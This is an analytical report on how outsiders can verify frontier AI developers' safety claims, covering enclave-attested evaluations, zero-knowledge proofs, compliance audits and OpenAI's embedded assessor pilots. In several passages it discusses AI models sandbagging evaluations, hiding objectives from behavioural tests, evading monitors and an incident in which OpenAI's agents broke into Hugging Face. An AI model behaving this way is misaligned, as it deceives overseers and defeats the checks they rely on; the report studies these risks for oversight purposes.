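The last step lets users confirm that the model answering them uses the audited weights. A release gate inside the company cannot prove this to an outsider. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident. However, the developer would have to use an enclave to serve every user who wants this proof, and the proof would cover classifiers and system prompts only if the enclave measured them too.

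The paper's pseudocode for the audit omits the result from the signed data, although the text says the attestation covers it. This is presumably a mistake, but a working system would have to correct it, because otherwise someone could attach a false result to a genuine attestation.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They measured speed in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

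| | Enclave on CPU | CPU without enclave | GPU, model not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times actually compares a CPU without an enclave to a GPU (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU without one.

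Speed is a bigger problem than cost. Suppose Larch were as small as this Llama model, and the 1,200 transcripts of its capability evaluation averaged 10,000 tokens each. Any developer could afford the enclave, which would cost about $700 instead of $14, but the evaluation would take 75 days on one machine instead of 17 hours.

The optional preparation step also weakens the proof. Schnabl and colleagues say it lets a developer convince others that testing the quantised model is a valid approximation, but the signature shows only where that model came from. The quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, which they attribute to lower precision and a shorter limit on how much text it could read at once. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a similar gap could keep a model below its alert threshold.

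### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPU enclaves might cut the overhead to about five times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports a much lower overhead on GPUs, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Unmodified software could lose 30–40%. Most of the loss came from communication, because the protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the CPU sends to the GPU. In a simulation of a model that needed about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on.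 Bundling the instructions cut the overhead to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so they presumably benefit from a low figure, but their paired comparisons are a sound method. They did not measure how long an enclave takes to start and produce its attestation, or test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

### A test of a Google model

Trask and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of a frontier-class model in which the model's owner could not see the questions and the evaluator could not see the weights. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a GPU enclave on Google Cloud, whereas a 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of test data. The questions, which no model had processed before, came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit for AI auditing, judged the answers.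 Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts.

The developer's code for running the model can itself contain trade secrets, but if the evaluator can't read it, the code might copy the questions out of the enclave unnoticed. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, while software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

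In the actual test, replacing all of Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its digest, and Google's own service verified the attestation.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in the verification, and many of the researchers work there. An enclave is normally reassuring because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat it, but it is less so when the cloud provider also owns the model being tested. The researchers disclose all this and plan to fix the technical gaps. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

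Tests of AI agents need a record of what the agent did as well as its final score. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that produces such a record. Before the agent starts, the system lists the tools and system calls the task should need. A monitor inside the enclave then compares each action with the list and blocks any that do not match. The enclave signs the record, which adds less than 1% to the running time. With this record, a reviewer could see that an agent never called the browser during eight of Larch's tasks. The system also uses a language model to check whether actions comply with privacy law. In those cases, the signature proves only that the model approved an action, and the model could be wrong.

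### A reference manifest published in advance

An enclave can prove that it ran a test with a particular digest, but not that this was the test the developer had promised. Bicakci addresses this with a reference manifest, a signed list of the approved digests. In his design for scoring grant applications, the list covers the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software. The agency puts the manifest in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, so it cannot later change the approved set-up without leaving a trace.

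For Larch, the developer could publish a manifest on March 1 with digests of the 60 tasks, the harness, the settings and the scoring program. If the team replaced ten hard tasks with easy ones the next day, the digest in the enclave's attestation would no longer match the manifest, and an outsider could see the mismatch without reading the tasks. The developer could add the model's digest later, since training may not be finished by March 1.

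A developer could still publish three manifests and later cite whichever gave the best result. The rules should specify which manifest is in force and who can replace it. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the organisation running the evaluation also maintains the manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to hold it. An outside custodian could also object to a weak test before it ran, though Bicakci's design does not depend on this.

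### The zero-knowledge alternative

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) explains how this could work for a language model. The developer publishes a commitment, a value like a digest that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. The checker needs only the commitment and the proof, and relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker.

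*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) extends this to whole evaluations. The developer proves that it has a model that reaches a certain score, and users later check that the same model is answering them. The proof hides the weights but reveals the model's general architecture.

Most of the work lies in proving that the developer multiplied large tables of numbers, called matrices, correctly. Suppose an input matrix X and a weight matrix W give Y:

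X = (1 2; 3 4), W = (5 6; 7 8), Y = (19 22; 43 50)

Instead of checking every multiplication, the method described by Wang combines the entries using a random number z. For matrices of this size, the following must hold:

Y₁₁ + zY₁₂ + z²Y₂₁ + z³Y₂₂ = (X₁₁ + z²X₂₁)(W₁₁ + zW₁₂) + (X₁₂ + z²X₂₂)(W₂₁ + zW₂₂)

With z = 10, both sides equal 54,539. If the developer had reported 23 instead of 22, the left side would be 54,549 and the check would fail. A wrong Y can pass for at most three values of z, and real systems choose z from an enormous range. With further cryptography, the developer can show that the equation holds while keeping W secret.

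This method reduces one matrix multiplication in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from about 88 million individual multiplications to roughly 4 million checks. Wang's proof of it still took about 2.4 days on a desktop computer. About 95% of that time was spent on the weight matrix, and later proofs can reuse that part. Verifying the proof took a third of a second. Wang says the method supports the whole model, but he timed only separate components.

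### How proving time grows

Proving time rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of tokens. *Sable* (2026) compares three systems on that basis, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second):

| System | Model | Time per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | No |
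| FlashProve | A much larger "mixture of experts" | 0.56 | Yes |

At 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, zkLLM would take about 804 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives the developers' figure as 803 seconds. At Sable's rates, proving 1,000 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model would take 15 to 24 seconds. Long inputs take more time per token than this, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

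The comparison slightly favors the newer systems. Sable ran on a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores as the one used for zkLLM. FlashProve's figure includes only active parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Even so, by late 2026 researchers had gone well beyond zkLLM's 13 billion parameters.

Not every published claim about model size is based on proving a complete model. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, estimates times for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations.

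Zero-knowledge proofs still slow computation far more than enclaves do. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times for proof systems with published figures, while a well-configured GPU enclave runs a few per cent slower. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work at once.

A faster method discloses some of the model's weights and checks only part of its calculation, so it could miss an error elsewhere. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network for checking. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model.

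Zero-knowledge proofs also can't keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer once the test begins, because the developer needs them to run the model and construct the proof. The evaluator can protect that test by sending the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights, but the developer could train its next model on them. An enclave can keep the questions secret even after the test.

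### What remains unproved

Suppose Larch's capability evaluation ran in an enclave under a manifest published on March 1, and the signed result was a score of 11 out of 60. Outsiders would then have good evidence that this test produced this score on this model. The 60 tasks might still be too easy, or have little relevance to the danger in question.

Secrecy can also make poor elicitation harder to notice. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases a single overall result, which protects the questions but hides the transcripts. Someone who sees only "11 of 60" can't tell that the browser failed on eight tasks. Testers also use transcripts to study why a model failed and improve their prompts, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Letting the auditor read the answers, as AVERI's staff did, helps with both problems but reveals more about the model.

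A capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If Larch could solve 25 tasks but deliberately failed 14 of them, the enclave would sign the same score of 11. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own weights or harness, because the digests would no longer match. But as Asad and Grunseid describe it, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch, so detecting later changes would require further checks. A model can also give wrong answers without changing any file.

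Enclave hardware can also be compromised. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks, including one that gives a processor false information about where its data is in memory. Checkers can reject software versions with known flaws, but a flaw discovered later may cast doubt on results already signed. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a customer renting a server, but a developer testing its own model in its own data centre has physical access and may have a motive to use it.

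Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers makes it harder to forge, because an attacker would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues note that compromising either chip could leak the model or the questions.

Enclaves do not prevent selective reporting by themselves either. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier laboratory privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. Even if enclaves had signed all 27 scores, the laboratory could still have published only one. Registering each run in advance would help, as it does with an ordinary audit log. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes its first statement before anyone uploads a model. If that statement went into the public log, the log would show that an audit had started even if no result was ever reported.

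### Can tests of behaviour support the claims that matter?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise the broader objection that tests of a model's behaviour, however well run, cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that such tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability or shows demographic bias.

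One analysis examined 21 laws, policies and other instruments. For each, it compared the access to a model that the instrument's safety claims seem to presume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. It calls the shortfall the "audit gap" and rates it as severe for California's SB 53 because, on its reading, the law's claims about catastrophic risk presume access to a model's internals that evaluators do not normally have.

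The argument about hidden objectives is right if the model hides them perfectly. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that Larch has a hidden objective. If a test can never detect one, a clean result leaves the chance at 5%. But if the test catches 60% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. But nobody knows the detection rate for a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, and repeating a test it has learned to recognise adds little evidence.

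The claim that governance "now demands" proof that a model has no hidden objectives is weaker. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks but does not require such proof. Seth and Sankarapu separate what a law accepts from what an outsider can verify, but deciding what a law "implicitly" presumes takes considerable judgement. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they say it dropped an earlier bill's civil-penalty apparatus and do not mention that it has civil penalties of its own.

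To remedy this, they propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal calculations. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. A probe that works on known examples of deception may also miss unfamiliar kinds.

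They suggest a pilot in which an outside verifier reproduces three kinds of internal evidence in an enclave, using pass marks set in advance and a fixed computing budget. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed, which is a good safeguard against selective reporting. They doubt that enclaves can yet host the largest models at a reasonable cost, but Asad and Grunseid's results, published a month later, suggest that cost is becoming less of an obstacle.

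However, the pilot would not settle the question that motivates it, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a bioweapon". The claim that a model has no hidden objective cannot be checked this way. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence is immature and say that governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if this evidence cannot be made reliable.

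Developers could narrow their claims now. No enclave or current test can establish that Larch has no hidden objectives, but an enclave could prove most of the narrower claim that an outside team ran specific tests on specific weights and found no sign of hidden objectives.

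## Review by outside assessors

An enclave can prove only what ran inside it. If Larch's team never ran the safeguard test, the enclave has no test result to sign. To find out what happened, an outsider has to read the company's records, talk to its staff and watch its systems work. Developers have begun to let outside reviewers do some of this, but on terms that limit what the reviewers can find.

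### Following one model through the records

Suppose a reviewer visits Larch's developer in April, a month after the release. Before opening the log, she reads the version of the framework that was in force on March 11 and lists the steps it required: the capability evaluation (A), the safeguard test (B), the risk report (C) and the sign-off (D). She also notes in advance what evidence she will accept for each step, so that she doesn't lower her standards when she sees a tidy set of files.

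The assessor follows A from the requirement to the raw output. She computes the digest of the file that customers are using, finds the log entry with the same digest, opens the linked transcripts and counts 1,200. Then she rescores a few of the 60 tasks herself.

The log has no entry for B, so she has no record to follow. She instead searches the company's storage for files that look like safeguard tests and tries to determine which model each one belongs to. This could turn up a test that someone filed under the wrong name, or a failed test that nobody logged.

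The reviewer interviews staff one at a time. "How did you test the model's safeguards?" is a better question than "Did you complete the safeguard test?" because nobody can answer it with just a yes. If two teams each thought the other had run the test, their separate accounts point to an oversight. If an engineer remembers a message from a manager telling her to leave the test until after the launch, the reviewer can ask to see it.

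She also watches an engineer submit a harmless dummy file with no evidence attached, to test the release gate. If the gate accepts it, every other release is in doubt too. If the gate rejects it, somebody probably overrode or bypassed the gate on March 11, and she can look for the override.

Her finding should claim no more than her evidence supports:

| What she found | What she can write |
|---|---|
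| No entry or transcripts, and both teams say they did not run B | The developer did not run the test |
| No entry, old transcripts deleted, staff unsure | There is no evidence that the developer ran the test |
| Transcripts of B for another digest | The developer tested a different version |
| A waiver with an outside timestamp of March 9 | The developer postponed the test with approval |

### How many records to read

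A large developer produces far more records than anyone can read, so reviewers take samples. If a fraction f of a very large set of records is faulty and a reviewer picks n at random, her chance of picking at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5% are faulty, she needs to pick 59 records for a 95% chance.

Sampling works well for transcripts. The browser failed on eight of Larch's tasks, which affected 160 of the 1,200 transcripts. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of these about 94% of the time, and an attentive reader would notice that the model had no working browser.

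Even a large sample of releases can too easily miss skipped steps. Suppose a developer released 40 versions in a year and skipped the safeguard test for two of them. A reviewer who sampled ten releases would have a 44% chance of including at least one of those two. She would need to sample 31 to raise that chance to 95%, so she might as well check all 40.

These figures hold only if the reviewer chooses the sample. A developer that chooses the 20 transcripts can leave out the eight awkward tasks, and one that learns the reviewer's choices early can tidy the files. She should also pick some records deliberately, such as releases made just before a deadline or waivers renewed several times. These steps do little to catch a good forgery, which can look perfect in any sample.

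### A proposal for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues worked out how a developer could commission a compliance review. They divide the reviewer's sources into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as public documents and organisation charts, describes how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, describes how it puts those intentions into practice.
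- Operational information, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures.
- Technical information comes from the models, monitoring systems and code.

They then suggest three versions of the review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
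| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Simple control framework | Detailed control framework |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Key outsiders learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company fell short | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
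| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would miss Larch's skipped test. The organisation chart would show a team responsible for safeguards, the published framework would include a commitment to test, and the company could truthfully announce that a Big Four firm had reviewed it. The more ambitious version would probably reveal the omission, since the reviewer would read Larch's risk report and could ask the testers about it. If the risk report contained a false claim that the test had taken place, the reviewer might need the technical records that only the comprehensive version includes.

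It makes sense to pair an accounting firm, which knows how to trace records, with an evaluation firm that knows what a serious safeguard test looks like. But evaluation firms also test models for developers, and a firm that tested Larch should not review its own work.

A yearly review could also find a missing test as late as a year after customers got the model. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by events such as a release, which could catch the missing test in time, but even their comprehensive version is yearly. When a developer changes its models every few weeks, the release gate has to stop untested models, and the reviewer's job is to check whether it does.

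### Costs and security risks

Reviews take up managers', lawyers' and engineers' time, in addition to the reviewer's fees. Some of these costs are fixed whatever the size of the review, so Homewood and colleagues accept that smaller AI companies may not be able to afford one. They suggest that the company appoint an employee to coordinate the reviewer's requests. This would save time, but a coordinator can also steer the reviewer away from people who might say something awkward for the company.

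Reviewers may also leak or steal what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In their main example, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfigured system during a compliance review and later used the flaw to reach Capital One's banking data. The count doesn't show how risky any one review is, because it leaves out the reviews and other contracts that went well. But a frontier developer's weights would be unusually valuable to a thief.

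The developer can reduce the risk of a reviewer leaking sensitive material by logging every file the reviewer opens, dividing the material among several reviewers and keeping the most secret documents in a supervised room. It can also show the reviewer less, but this makes a skipped step easier to miss. A reviewer checking whether the safeguard test took place needs the digest, the transcripts and the computing records, but not a copy of the weights. A company that withholds the records she needs on security grounds should have to explain why.

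The reviewer may also wrongly conclude that the company skipped a required step, which would damage its reputation, or that it completed every step, which would give everyone else misplaced confidence. However, Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so a review may deter them from skipping some tests even if the reviewer would not have noticed.

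### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and lets an auditor draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 is not yet feasible, and neither is AAL-4, which is needed to rule out significant deception.

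An AAL-1 audit might well catch the original gap at Larch, because nobody hid it. If a manager had forged an entry for the safeguard test, an AAL-1 auditor could easily accept it. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to compare the entry with the computing records and find that no such job ran, but someone who also controlled those records could still deceive the auditor. The audits available to companies today are therefore best at finding careless omissions, and a clean result is much weaker evidence against deliberate ones.

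Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own methods and criteria instead of confirming tests that the company picked. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence its conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audit of Larch might lapse if the developer replaced a classifier.

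### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three people from safety nonprofits investigate, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read all of these in six days, three people would each have to read about 3,900 a day. The investigators instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong,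 overconfident or missing key details.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That is true, and the investigators were open about it. The investigation still gave the public an account of the attack that did not come only from OpenAI. However, the investigators were examining an incident after it happened and did not set out to check whether OpenAI had completed every step in its framework.

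OpenAI has also worked with METR on an exercise to stress-test its monitors, the systems that watch for bad behaviour by models, and has provisionally agreed to another.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Evaluators have long complained that they get access to models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it offers the service itself, but its point about timing is right.

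On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. There is less reason to delay a finding that nobody ran a test, because it gives attackers much less to use.

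OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
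| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which the company has not defined | Lessons as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

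None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI completed the steps its framework requires. Transluce comes closest, because it will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests and see safety case documents. It might notice a missing test, but it could do everything it agreed to without asking for a list of required steps.

### Access, redaction and staff

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full,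 unredacted report.

OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the public version. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Larch were such a model, Transluce could tell the board committee, but not the public, about serious faults in its tests. This is a large exception because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

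Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI may redact evidence too, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. With that explanation, readers will at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

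Employees' statements are harder for Apollo to use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a rule that Apollo may publish information from staff discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had tested Larch's safeguards, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to publish this, such as a log with no entry for the test. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens interviews when no document records what happened, which is when they are most useful.

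### The objections, and OpenAI's replies

Researchers outside the company quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the staff messaging system. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches an Apollo assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

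OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims.

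The access an assessor needs depends on the question. To find out whether a model behaved deceptively during training, METR needs transcripts and checkpoints far more than office messages. But those messages may be the best evidence of whether somebody skipped a step. The Boeing investigators reconstructed the opening of the door plug partly from informal messages, since no official record existed. An assessor at OpenAI could not do the same without access to Slack, and the employee who knew about a cancelled test might not be on the approved list.

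OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make employees more cautious about speaking to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Whoever is right, employees now have reason to check what they can share before speaking to an assessor, and some will decide to say nothing.

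### The dispute with Apollo

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that the assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including its transcripts and monitors, that they can contact staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

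If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo does not have the access it needs for its assessment. Apollo agreed to assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. Even complete records of one training run could not settle that claim, because the relevant evidence is in the records of staff using the models. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

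Such a report would be frustrating but still useful. Outsiders would learn from it that nobody independent has confirmed the claim, which is better than a review that reports no problems but could not have found any. The report would also test whether the right to describe a review's limits publicly gives an assessor any bargaining power.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman responded by promising the same for OpenAI. METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold for automated AI research, which shows that an evaluator can rely on a developer's private data and still publish a conclusion inconvenient to the developer.

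METR reviewed Anthropic's risk analysis, whereas a compliance review checks whether a company carried out the safety steps it was required to take. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews from third parties. How much the public gains from these reviews depends on what the companies disclose. Anthropic wrote the account of its four shortfalls in 2024 itself, but the account was unusually specific, with dates and reasons, and sets a reasonable standard for an outside reviewer's published findings.

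### Who pays, and who is available

An assessor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it. Transluce uses computing power, equipment and desks supplied by OpenAI for the pilot but takes no payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement for the broader assessment it hopes to do in 2027, and depending on a developer for access can give an assessor the same reason to avoid offending it.

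Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The work may improve safety a good deal without giving outsiders much information.

OpenAI's terms for the assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, with waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for the most accommodating auditor. Standard terms would also make assessors' conclusions easier to compare. Under OpenAI's four agreements, each assessor negotiated different access, so a reader has to study the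 terms first.

Changing who pays the auditor would be a stronger measure. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditor, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

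Few people can do this work. An auditor needs expertise in evaluation, security and governance, and developers are competing to hire many of the same specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia to cover the missing skills, and propose a tiered accreditation programme. Governments could create steady demand by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy. If the field grows too quickly, however, inexperienced auditors working from a standard form may only check that the developer's paperwork is complete.

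The shortage of qualified assessors is another reason to separate simple checks from difficult ones. Software and a junior auditor can establish that Larch's log has no safeguard test. The few people who can judge the quality of a safeguard test should spend their six weeks or four months doing that.

### The White House accord

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it is not legally enforceable.

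OpenAI connects its embedded assessments to this promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. He hopes the company will treat the pilots as a step toward the access it promised.

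An assessment of safety controls might not check whether staff applied them to every model. An auditor could examine Larch's safeguard test and report that it is well designed, without noticing that the team skipped it before release. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, will at least cover whether the company followed its plan. Until then, companies that signed the accord could ask their auditors to add a table listing every model released or put into internal use that year, each required step, and whether the auditor saw evidence that staff completed it.

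## Alleged breaches and how they are tested

No outsider has such a table for any frontier developer. People who suspect a missed step must rely on what the company has published, such as release dates, system cards and policies. If a system card has no safeguard results, the team may never have run the test, may still have been running it at launch, or may have finished it and left the results out. A rushed test is harder to spot because the card can still look complete.

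### Three early disputes

In June 2024, the New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The board was a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review major releases. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4, then confirmed that it did and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Without that admission, comparing the board's minutes with the date of the first test would have settled the matter.

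A month later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. The complaint was about haste, since nobody showed that the company had skipped a test. A log of each run's length would show how little time the team had, but identifying what the team gave up would require a plan written beforehand. The complaint recurred in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes.

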